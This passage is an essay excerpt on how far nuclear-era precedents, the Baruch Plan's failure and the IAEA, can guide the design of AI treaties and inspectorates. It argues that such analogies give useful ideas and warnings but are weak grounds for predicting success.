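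This defence is strong, but it is weaker for some warnings than for concepts or bold options. A warning that an AI plan will fail because a similar nuclear plan failed is also a prediction. Hatz reports four explanations for why the Baruch Plan lost support: Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. She also cites a RAND report by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. With five explanations for one case, nobody can be confident about which mistake an AI treaty has to avoid.

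The defence also doesn't help anyone who cites a precedent to predict success. The concept of mutual AI malfunction may be clear and useful, but it might not deter a real government. The history of the IAEA can give the designer of an AI inspectorate ideas and a list of problems to expect. But to estimate the chance that the inspectorate would work, the designer would have to compare successful inspectorates with failed ones and with agreements that had no inspectors.
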